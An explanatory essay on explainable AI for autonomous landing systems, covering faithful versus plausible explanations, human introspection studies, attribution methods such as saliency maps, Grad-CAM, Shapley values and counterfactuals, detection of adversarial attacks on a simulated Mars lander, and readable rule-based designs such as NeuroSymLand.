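Imagine a drone with a failing battery above a usable grass verge. Landing there is worth 0.80. There is a park farther on, which the camera can't see yet. In the training flights, parks like it were empty seven times in ten, and landing in an empty one was worth 1.0. Otherwise the drone had to settle for a poorer place, worth 0.5. Flying on is therefore worth

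$$0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85,$$

and the drone passes over the verge. An explanation based on the camera image would have to find fault with the verge, but there's nothing wrong with it. The reason is a probability that came from training, combined with an expectation about how well the drone itself will cope when it reaches the park.

If the park turns out to be full of people, the controller sees a drone that gave up a good site for a bad one, even if the choice was sensible given the odds. But if the training simulator contained far more empty parks than the real world does, the choice was a mistake. Engineers couldn't tell this from a recording of the flight alone and would have to examine the training flights too.

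People often have to infer a policy's expectations from its behaviour, as Iiyama and colleagues did with their simulated lander. Saulières distinguishes methods that explain a whole sequence of actions from those that explain a single action, and passing over the verge makes more sense as part of a sequence.

### Finding the error

The operator often wants an explanation because something looks wrong, and a system built in stages can go wrong at any stage. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides a self-driving car's work into perception, localisation (finding its own position), planning and control. Even when localisation and control work correctly, a system can choose a bad landing site because of what it perceived, how it scored the sites, or what its designers asked for.

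Suppose a drone lands on a frozen pond and falls through the ice. The network may have labelled the ice as grass. Or it may have labelled the ice correctly, but the formula weighted a short flight so heavily that the pond scored higher than a field farther away. Or every label and weight may have worked as intended, but the company never specified that the ground had to support the drone.

A heat map of the pixels that influenced the label might show the confusion with grass, but it would look normal if the fault lay in the weight on distance. The score's arithmetic would show that weight, but not whether the label was correct. Neither would reveal the missing requirement, because a factor that nobody included has no pixels or weight to show. In one real case of such an omission, Autoland does not check notices of closed runways.

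### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what determined the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. The Colorado broadcast gave a plausible reason that was false, but an explanation can also be unfaithful even when everything it says about the ground is true.

Suppose a company trains a network on photographs in which nearly all the safe sites are lawns, and the network learns to give high scores to anything green. The company then trains a separate program to write reasons, using examples written by pilots. The drone picks a lawn, and the display reads "flat and free of obstacles". That is true, and a pilot would have given the same reason, but the network chose the lawn for its colour and may later choose a pond covered in algae. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes, an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model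 reached the same conclusion in another way.

The faithful explanation would have been "large green area". Most controllers would find that a poor reason to land anywhere, so it is less plausible than the pilot-like sentence. It is also far more useful, because it should make them distrust the network.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that an explanation helps users make better decisions doesn't prove it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though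 the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model, because any explanation is an approximation that leaves something out. They ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. This is difficult because the existing tests are indirect and their results can vary between tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Similarly, *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the reasoning that language models write out before an answer as often plausible but not reliably faithful.

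### The whole model or one decision

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, while a local explanation accounts for one decision. Engineers might run a drone's network on 10,000 recorded approaches and find that lidar mattered more than the camera in 9,600 of them. "The network relies mainly on lidar" would be a fair global explanation. But over wet tarmac, where the lidar may get few returns, the network's decision could depend mainly on the camera. A controller who knew only the global explanation might ignore a shadow in the camera image that had just misled the network.

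Local explanations have the opposite limitation, since fifty accurate accounts of landings on grass don't show what the network would do over snow. A company deciding whether to buy the drone needs a global explanation, along with test results, because it needs to know how the drone will behave in places where nobody has flown it. During a flight, the controller needs a local explanation, preferably one that compares the chosen site with the next best.

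A short hand-written formula can explain both how the system behaves overall and why it made a particular choice, because anyone can put the day's numbers into it. For a large network, the global explanation is usually a summary with exceptions, and an operator can't tell from the summary whether today's case is one of them.

### Human pilots as the comparison

One could object that pilots can't fully explain their choices either, and people let them fly. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue more generally in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people may hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Young (2022) describes work by Bonezzi and colleagues, who also think people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

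In a classic study, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by naming causes that seem plausible, and are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

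That conclusion now looks too strong. Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, though they added that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. People choosing among identical stockings also have no good reason to report, whereas two runways usually differ in ways that matter.

Later experiments on "choice blindness" seemed to support them. In the first, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They reported the swap in only 13% of trials. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with 64 people and measured their pupils. The pupils widened after a swap whether or not the person mentioned it, which suggests that many people notice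 the swap but keep quiet. The study is small, and some of its comparisons rest on as few as 11 people. It is also better evidence that people notice the swap than that their explanations are faithful, because someone who notices and still gives reasons for preferring the wrong face has given an unfaithful explanation.

The experiment closest to choosing a landing site is by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films (1 would be perfect agreement).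 Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly.

People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance. They still did better than observers who had seen all the same choices and were paid for accuracy, so they weren't simply inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. However, the study didn't involve landing decisions, and the researchers supplied the list of attributes, so participants didn't have to find words for what had influenced them.

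The same kind of analysis has been done with pilots. *The Use of Weather Information in Aeronautical Decision-Making* (Driskill, Weissmuller and colleagues, 1997) had 326 pilots rate how comfortable they would be making various flights, and estimated from the ratings how much weight each pilot gave to cloud height, visibility and rain or snow. Pilots generally let good conditions on one factor make up for poor conditions on another, but sometimes a single bad factor put them off. Garmin's patent combines a weighted sum with a penalty in much the same way. Because the study inferred the pilots' weights from their ratings, it doesn't show whether they could have reported those weights accurately.

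Pilots probably can't report everything that influences their decisions. According to the British Psychological Society's magazine The Psychologist, nearly 200 pilots judged cloud and visibility by eye after seeing a forecast, and they tended to rate conditions as better if the forecast had been favourable. A pilot influenced in this way could sincerely give "good visibility" as the reason for continuing and not mention the forecast.

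It follows that demanding a complete causal account from a model is unreasonable, since no pilot can provide one. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of hiring committees, which explain a rejection by citing weak references rather than describing what happened in their members' brains. A captain who cites a crosswind gives a similarly coarse reason, which is enough for most purposes. It also follows that a convincing reason from either a pilot or a program needs checking.

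This doesn't mean that operators should accept a model's choices without reasons. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* argues that even if opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, it can still be right to ask for more transparency. There are good reasons to agree in aviation. Examiners have tested the captain, and other pilots know from experience how pilots tend to go wrong. A captain who tells the dispatcher that crosswind ruled out an airport can also be questioned about it, and has some incentive to act consistently afterwards. But a separate program that writes reasons for a network may have no influence on what the network does next. A fault in a network may also recur in every aircraft that carries it.

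Engineers can test a model in ways they can't test a captain's memory of an approach, which also makes a higher standard practical for models. They can run the same descent through a network a thousand times, remove the shadow from the image, and see whether the choice changes.

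## Explanations computed after the decision

Most methods for explaining a neural network are post-hoc, meaning that a separate program explains the decision after the model has made it. The program either reruns the network with altered inputs or calculates from its internal numbers how the output would respond to a change. The explanation often consists of attributions, numbers that measure how much each input contributed to the output. The common methods measure different things, so an operator can misinterpret a correct result.

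| Method | Question it answers | Cost for $n$ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which inputs would change the score most if they moved slightly? | One forward and one backward pass through the network |
| Grad-CAM | Which parts of the image raised the score? | About the same |
| Shapley values | How much of the difference from a baseline does each input account for? | Up to $2^n$ runs, or fewer with approximations |
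| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have altered the choice? | A search, often with many runs |

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to each input. For a score $y$ and an input $x_i$, the software calculates

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

which is how much the score would change per unit of change in that input. For a camera image, it does this for every pixel and displays the results as a heat map. Training a network requires the same kind of derivative, so the tools already exist, and a map usually takes only a few times as long as the decision itself.

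In the example of the drone with three candidate sites, the score was clearance times flatness, minus 0.2 times distance, and B beat A by 0.645 to 0.620. At B, the size of the score's derivative is 0.95 for clearance, 0.70 for flatness and 0.2 for distance, so clearance looks most important and distance least. This helps someone decide which measurement to recheck, because an error in B's clearance would change the score most. But it doesn't explain why B won, since B had worse clearance than A and won only because it was closer.

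The derivatives also depend on the units. If the formula measured distance in kilometres, rewriting it in metres would reduce the derivative for distance from 0.2 to 0.0002, but the drone would make the same choices.

Saliency maps can also be misleading when a network is very confident. Many networks end with an S-shaped function that squeezes the result between 0 and 1, and its slope at an output of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only about 0.015 at 0.985, the average output of Moghe and Zanetti's network for hazardous cells it wrongly labelled safe. A saliency map of such a cell could be faint everywhere, even though something in the terrain data led to the mistake.

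Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues, reduces both problems. It averages the derivative over a series of inputs that change gradually from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input $x$, and multiplies the average by the total change:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum, so using 50 steps takes about as long as computing 50 saliency maps.

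### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced a method for image networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016). These networks slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps $A^k$ of the last such layer. It first works out how much each map matters to the score by averaging the derivatives over the map's $Z$ cells, then adds the maps together with those weights:

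$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose a network that scores safety has one filter for even texture, with a weight of 0.6, and another for sharp edges, with a weight of −0.4. A patch of lawn with activations of 0.9 and 0.1 gets $0.54 - 0.04 = 0.50$ and appears bright on the map. A boulder with activations of 0.2 and 0.9 gets $0.12 - 0.36 = -0.24$, which the formula replaces with 0. The boulder therefore looks the same on the map as ground that had no effect, even though it lowered the site's score. Engineers who want to see the boulder have to make a second map for the network's "unsafe" output, if it has one.

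The map is also coarse. If the last layer divides a view of ground 40 metres wide into an 8 by 8 grid, each cell is 5 metres across, large enough to contain a parked car. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by combining the map with a pixel-by-pixel one.

A sharper map still shows only where the network's evidence came from. It would highlight the lawn both for the network from the previous section, which gives high scores to anything green, and for a network that had learned to recognise flat ground. A controller seeing the first map might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the network's score depended on the lawn being flat.

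### Shapley values

Clearance and flatness multiply each other, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Replacing B's values with A's one at a time and adding up the effects therefore fails to explain B's win over A. B would have scored 0.190 higher with A's clearance, 0.105 lower with A's flatness, and 0.080 lower with A's distance. So the contributions of B's values are −0.190, +0.105 and +0.080, which add up to −0.005 and would mean that A had won.

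Shapley values solve this by averaging. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the value for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and all the others have baseline values. This is equivalent to switching the inputs from baseline to actual one by one, noting how much each switch changes the output, and averaging over every possible order.

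The comparison of B with A uses A's values as the baseline. Switching clearance from 0.90 to 0.70 lowers the score by 0.160 if flatness still has A's value and by 0.190 if flatness already has B's. Each case occurs in half of the orders in which the features can be switched, so the Shapley value for clearance is the average, −0.175. The same calculation gives the other features' Shapley values.

| Input | B compared with A | B compared with C |
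|---|---|---|
| Clearance | −0.175 | −0.181 |
| Flatness | +0.120 | +0.371 |
| Distance | +0.080 | +0.020 |
| Total margin | +0.025 | +0.210 |

Distance contributes more than three times B's whole margin over A, but only about a tenth of B's margin over C. Even for this small formula, the importance of distance depends on which site B is compared with. In the comparison with A, B's better flatness contributes more than distance, but not enough to make up for its worse clearance. For this formula, integrated gradients gives the same values if A is the baseline. With a baseline of zero for every input, it gives clearance +0.333 instead of −0.175. A display of attributions has to state the baseline, or the operator can't tell whether clearance helped B or hurt it.

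Shapley values also divide credit between sensors that work together. In the earlier case of a shadow on level grass, the camera's two effects, −0.3 and −0.1, average to a Shapley value of −0.2, and the lidar's value is +0.5. In the case where both sensors showed boulders, the Shapley values split the blame equally. This is a sensible convention, but it hides that either sensor alone would have been enough.

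The main practical difficulty is the number of runs. Three inputs have 8 combinations, but the 44 inputs of Iiyama and colleagues' landing policy have about 18 trillion. *T-Explainer* (2024) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard (no known method stays fast as the problem grows) and that its running time rises exponentially with the number of inputs. Most people therefore use SHAP, a family of approximations that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. KernelSHAP, the version that works with any type of model, is slower than those designed for particular types, according to *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021). *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) points out that KernelSHAP's results also lack formal guarantees.

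Even the approximations can be slow. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a study of explanation methods in business research, one SHAP explanation took about 30 seconds on average, and about 90 seconds for the more accurate models. LIME, a faster method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one input, took 0.05 days of computing for the whole study, compared with 27.6 days for SHAP. Those times come from a large server and models unlike a lander's, but 1,000 runs of Moghe and Zanetti's hazard network would still take 67 seconds on a desktop graphics card. Perseverance's vision system had about 25 seconds to do its whole job.

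Another difficulty is choosing what to substitute for a missing input. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) explains that SHAP calculations commonly assume the inputs are independent, but camera and lidar readings of the same ground are far from independent. Combining one site's image with another site's heights can produce a crater that appears in the image but is flat in the lidar data. The network's output for this impossible ground then becomes part of the explanation.

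### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the choice. For the three-site formula, one line of algebra is enough to find it. A wins if $0.95s - 0.02$ is less than 0.620, where $s$ is B's clearance, so $s$ would have to fall from 0.70 to below about 0.674. This is the smallest change to any single number that would reverse the result. A's flatness, for example, would have to rise from 0.80 to above 0.828, or B's distance from 0.1 to above 0.225.

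This is probably the most useful of the four explanations for a controller deciding whether to override the drone, because the controller can compare it directly with the camera model's accuracy. The threshold of 0.674, for instance, is within the 0.65 to 0.75 range from the earlier example of repeated passes. But the threshold for one number can make a choice look safer than it is. An error of only 0.01 in each of the four clearance and flatness values, all in A's favour, would also have made A win.

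Which change counts as smallest also depends on how the designer compares different kinds of change. A clearance error of 0.026 is numerically smaller than a distance error of 0.125, but the navigation system may be much more or much less accurate than the camera model. A sensible approach is to divide each change by the typical error in that measurement.

A counterfactual for a camera image requires a search through thousands or millions of pixel values, and the smallest change found is often useless to a person. It may be faint noise spread across the image, with no visible difference in the ground. To get an answer like "the drone would have chosen A if a van had been parked at B", engineers have to restrict the search to changes that could really happen, which usually requires a simulator or a program that can edit images realistically. Saulières reports that counterfactual methods are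 under-represented in research on explaining policies learned by trial and reward. Such policies pose another problem, because changing one action may not affect where the vehicle lands if later actions correct for it.

### Explanations that detect attacks

An attacker can make deliberate use of the same faint noise. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker calculates which way to adjust each pixel to increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount:

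$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $L$ measures the network's error and $\epsilon$ is the strength of the attack. In *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC*, Wang and Aouf (2024) used SHAP values to detect such attacks on a simulated Mars landing.

Wang and Aouf's policy steers towards a fixed target in Jezero Crater using only the current and previous camera images, each 24 by 24 pixels. Without attacks, it landed successfully in all 300 test runs. Calculating SHAP values for every pixel would have taken too much computation, so they calculated them for the 16 numbers that the network compresses the images into. The policy controls thrust in three directions, so there are 48 SHAP values at each step. They trained another neural network on 60,000 examples to tell normal sets of values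 from attacked ones, then tested the complete system in 30 descents at each strength of attack.

| Attack strength $\epsilon$ | Successful landings | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 100% | 84.0% |
| 5/255 | 40% | 98.9% |
| 10/255 | 20% | 99.4% |
| 15/255 | 3.3% | 99.8% |
| 20/255 | 0% | 99.6% |

The detector worked well against attacks strong enough to prevent landings, and the attack it often missed did no harm. However, the reported accuracy combines normal and attacked images, so the table doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. Wang and Aouf also didn't compare the detector with one that uses the 16 numbers directly, so it isn't clear that the SHAP values were needed.

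The European Space Agency, which funded the work, describes a harder test in *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024). The attack ended before the landing and left the lander in situations that weren't in its training, so the detector had to distinguish attacks from unfamiliar views. Accuracy fell to 90.2%, or 92.9% when the detector used a newer type of network. The team didn't test the landing system on real images, but they did use real images to test a related system that guides one spacecraft towards another. When they projected the noise onto a physical target, detection fell to 80%.

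Only the detector used these explanations, and no operator saw them. The detector works without names for the 16 numbers. A mission engineer could learn from the SHAP values that number 7 had raised the upward thrust, but not what number 7 stood for. The detector's alarm would be easier to use, but Wang and Aouf don't say what a lander should do after an alarm.

### A route around a no-fly zone

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applies saliency to a route. A simulated aircraft crosses a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step it turns 5 degrees left, turns 5 degrees right or flies straight. The policy network receives six numbers (the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, the distance to the target and the zone's two coordinates) and estimates the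 total future reward $Q$ for each action. The aircraft takes the action with the highest estimate, and the explanation is the derivative of that estimate with respect to each input, shown as a bar chart.

In the flight that Mehmeti and colleagues describe, the saliency of the zone's coordinates peaked at steps 150 to 200, as the aircraft passed the zone, and the distance to the target dominated after that. They interpret this as the policy shifting its priority from safety to reaching its goal. There are two reasons to doubt this account, although a controller would find it easy to believe.

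The derivative measures how the zone's position affects the value of the best action, not how it affects the choice between actions. Suppose that moving the zone by a mile would lower the estimates for left, straight and right by 10 points each. The zone would have a high saliency, but the aircraft would still make the same turn. To explain a left turn, the software should take the derivative of the difference between the estimates for turning left and flying straight.

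The zone also has the same position throughout the published set-up. If it never moved during training, the network had no examples to show how the zone's position matters. The derivatives for its coordinates would then partly reflect the random numbers used to start training. A simple check would be to move the zone and see whether the aircraft still avoided it. No air traffic controllers took part in the study, so its suggestion that the charts would increase controllers' trust is untested.

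### Crater detection for lunar landing

A lander can work out its position by recognising craters. *Explainable Convolutional Networks for Crater Detection and Lunar Landing Navigation* (Song, Aouf and colleagues, 2024) describes two networks for this, one that finds craters and one that estimates how the lander has moved between images. Both include attention layers, which multiply each part of a feature map by a weight between 0 and 1. The weights form a mask that engineers can display as a heat map. The network computes these masks as part of its decision, but they raise the same questions of interpretation as post-hoc explanations.

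The team trained and tested the crater detector on 34,300 artificial images from 343 simulated descents. Adding attention layers raised the share of craters it found from 92.6% to 93.4%, and the share of its detections that were correct from 84.0% to 84.6%. The team shuffled all the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so nearly identical images from one descent could appear in both, which may have made the results look better than they would be on new terrain. The attention layers also reduced the typical error in the position estimates from about 7.6 metres to 1.1 metres. Each estimate took 0.22 seconds on an ordinary processor with or without attention layers, so the masks added little or no delay.

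The masks were harder to interpret. In the first attention layer, flat ground had high weights and craters had low ones. Some middle layers highlighted craters. The masks in the deepest layers had no clear relation to the image and were similar across different images, with correlations above 0.75. Song and colleagues suggest that the early layers find craters and the deep layers convert these findings into the required output. That is plausible, but it means the masks closest to the output are the least informative about any particular image.

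The team measured how well the masks explained the network by correlating them with the craters' true positions. The correlation shows where the weights are high or low, but not whether a crater's weight affected its detection. Setting the weight to zero and rerunning the network would have tested this more directly. The evaluation used only images and did not involve pilots or mission staff. A journal version, *XAttDnet*, followed in October 2025.

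### JPL's ranking of neurons

Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran a test of that kind. In *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*, Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort Mars rover images into five classes: close-up rock, distant landscape, drill hole, sun and other rover part. It classified 84.2% of 153 test images correctly. They then used integrated gradients to calculate how much each neuron (one of the network's internal numbers), rather than each pixel, contributed to each class.

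One highly ranked neuron raised the network's confidence in "distant landscape" when that was the right answer and lowered it for the other classes. It also wrongly raised that confidence slightly for some pictures of the sun. An engineer can learn from this which mistakes a neuron contributes to, but not what pattern in the image it responds to.

To check the rankings, the team switched off neurons in one layer and measured how accuracy changed. Accuracy fell quickly when they began with the highest-ranked neurons, and much more slowly when they began with the lowest-ranked ones or chose at random. When they switched off the 400 neurons that contributed most to "drill hole", the network recognised none of the drill holes but did as well as before on the other classes. This is good evidence that the attributions identified neurons the network used to recognise drill holes.

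The rankings also helped the team shrink the network. Switching off 95% of the neurons in three layers cut accuracy on the training images from 91.6% to 56.7%, and retraining raised it to 88.9%. A smaller network suits a rover's computer and is easier to test. But retraining changes the weights, so explanations of the original network may not apply to the smaller one. The tools are for engineers, and the team didn't test whether they helped anyone plan a drive or accept a model.

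### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Switching off neurons is a form of deletion test. For images, the test removes the pixels with the highest attributions and checks whether this changes the score more than removing random pixels does. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), for example, tracks a network's output as parts of the image are removed.

This test has to replace the missing pixels with something, and the replacement can itself affect the result. A black square on a picture of the Moon looks like a deep shadow or a hole. If the safety score drops when the square covers a patch of level ground, the level ground may have mattered, or the network may have treated the square as a hazard. Average grey or invented terrain can also affect the score, though in different ways, so engineers should repeat the test with several kinds of filling. Deletion can also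 miss an input that another one duplicates, as in the boulder case.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different way to test saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A network's weights contain what it has learned, so an explanation of its behaviour should change when random numbers replace them. They randomised the whole network at once, then layer by layer, then single layers, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise its examples.

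According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation (a modified saliency method) and Guided Grad-CAM, depended on neither the weights nor the training data. Such maps can still look convincing. An edge detector, which uses no information from the network, also produces neat outlines of the objects in a picture. On a lunar image it would trace crater rims and boulders, the features an engineer would hope to see in an explanation of a hazard map.

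Later work has partly corrected this result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. Its experiments trained networks to label only one of the two objects in each picture. Ordinary saliency maps and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and the maps from both methods were visibly different for a random network. The 2018 failures are therefore a weaker reason to reject Guided Backpropagation than they first seemed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found, like the original tests, that methods that leave the derivatives unmodified respond to randomised weights, but it also found that the results depend on how the randomisation is done.

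Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts it to networks that locate objects in an image, the type that Song and colleagues used for craters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image network and finds that randomising the weights changes the maps considerably. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are the ones the network really uses, but passing the test doesn't establish this. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless random pattern would also pass, because its pattern would change whenever the weights did. Failing the test is still a good reason to doubt that a map is faithful.

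The two-object experiments suggest a stronger test, in which researchers know in advance which input the network must use. Engineers could render artificial terrain where the lidar heights determine whether a site is safe and the camera image is unrelated to safety. If a network trained on this terrain performed well on new examples, it must be relying on the lidar, and an attribution method that gave the camera most of the credit would be wrong.

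## Decisions made by readable rules over learned perception

Engineers can build an interpretable model, whose decision steps a person can follow, instead of explaining an unreadable network afterwards. In one such design for landing, a network labels the camera image, and readable rules use those labels to decide where to land.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that nobody should use an unreadable model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives if a readable one would perform as well.

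Rudin says a more complicated model often doesn't predict better on structured data, though many people assume it does. Structured data means tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as runway length. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Larger gains came from reading the models to find faults in the data, then correcting those faults.

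Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate readable models to exist. A limited amount of data usually allows many different models to perform about equally well. The larger this collection, which she calls a Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a readable model. She presents this as a theory, and it doesn't provide a way to find the readable model.

Rudin next argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched a complicated model in every case could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true without copying the model, such as the earlier counterfactual that site A would have won if B's clearance had been below about 0.674. Rudin's separate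 objection to counterfactuals is that they don't help a user who has information the model lacks.

Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. If they could read the model, they would see the omission and could allow for it. A pilot who has heard that a runway is closed similarly needs to know whether the software has taken the closure into account.

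Rudin concludes with two possible laws. The stricter would ban an unreadable model wherever a readable one performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations to report how well readable methods did on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version that puts the burden of proof on the organisation using the model, and predicts that unreadable models would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

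She admits that readable models take more work. Someone who knows the field has to define what "readable" means there, and the search for a short, accurate set of rules can be very slow. One common approach looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f),$$

where the error is the share of training examples that $f$ gets wrong and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

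### Whether readability costs accuracy

The main objection is that readable models are less accurate. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes more readable models as generally less accurate. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an ethical version of the objection by Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Similarly, if an unreadable network crashed fewer drones, a company that rejected it would be accepting more crashes.

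Experiments on tabular data suggest that readable models usually perform only slightly worse than black-box ones. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 real datasets by the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Four types of black-box model averaged 0.917, and a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input reached 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between inputs, which such a sum can't represent. The gap to the best of the four black boxes may be larger, since that model presumably scored above their average.

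*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two other studies. One found a limited loss of accuracy across 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, and the other found no direct trade-off in real policy settings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest structure took much longer to train.

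All this evidence comes from tables or similar data, whereas a landing drone starts with a picture. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition and that "readable" is harder to define for images, since a short rule about individual pixels would mean nothing. Her example of a readable image model is a bird-identification network by Chen, Li and colleagues. It compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. A landing version could show which lawn from its training photographs a patch of ground resembled. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so it might match a pond covered in algae to that lawn.

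Using a network for perception and readable rules for the decision avoids some of this difficulty. Once the network has turned the picture into named objects, the rest of the decision uses structured data, where the case for readable models is strongest.

### How NeuroSymLand chooses a site

NeuroSymLand, a research system for drones developed mainly at Macquarie University in Sydney, divides the work this way. *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (Qian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes it most fully, and *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) updates that description.

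The drone has a single camera pointing down. A small neural network gives each pixel a probability for each of 19 categories, including grass, paved area, water and person. Hand-written code groups the pixels into regions, discards very small ones, and estimates properties such as area and flatness. It also checks whether one region contains, touches or is near another.

The result is a probabilistic scene graph, in which every object, property and relationship has a probability. The code combines probabilities when several objects could trigger the same rule. If a patch of ground has a probability of 0.6 of being near one obstacle and 0.5 of being near another, the probability that it is near at least one is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$.

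The rules are in Scallop, a programming language for logic with probabilities. One of them is

`hazard(x) :- landable_area(x), tree(y), near_to(x, y)`

which means that region x is hazardous if the drone could land on it, y is a tree, and x is near y. Paved ground, dirt and grass count as landable. Other rules reject ground near water, next to a pool or too small to land on. The last rule calls a region safe if it is landable and no hazard rule applies. Ground is therefore safe by default. The system has no category for ice, so a frozen pond would have to count as something else, and the rules might not reject it.

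An engineer can find possible gaps in the rules by reading them. The published rules about people and cars inside a landing area mention only paved ground, so none of them covers someone sitting on grass. The published list is only a sample, and the full set may include such a rule. If a single network chose the landing site directly from the image, engineers would have to find the gap by testing.

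A language model drafted the rules from scene graphs of 72 images. Experts looked at the sites the draft rules chose, along with short summaries of which rules had applied, and gave feedback in ordinary language. The language model then redrafted the rules, typically in no more than two rounds. The language model doesn't run during a flight. The summaries were automatic translations of the rules, so a mistake in a summary could have led the experts to approve a faulty rule unless they read the rule itself.

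A region must then pass a check over $T$ consecutive frames. It fails if the rules call it hazardous in any of them, or if its position or size changes abruptly. The software scores each region $v$ for a mission $m$ with

$$C_m(v) = I_T(v)\sum_k \omega_{m,k}\, b_{m,k}(v),$$

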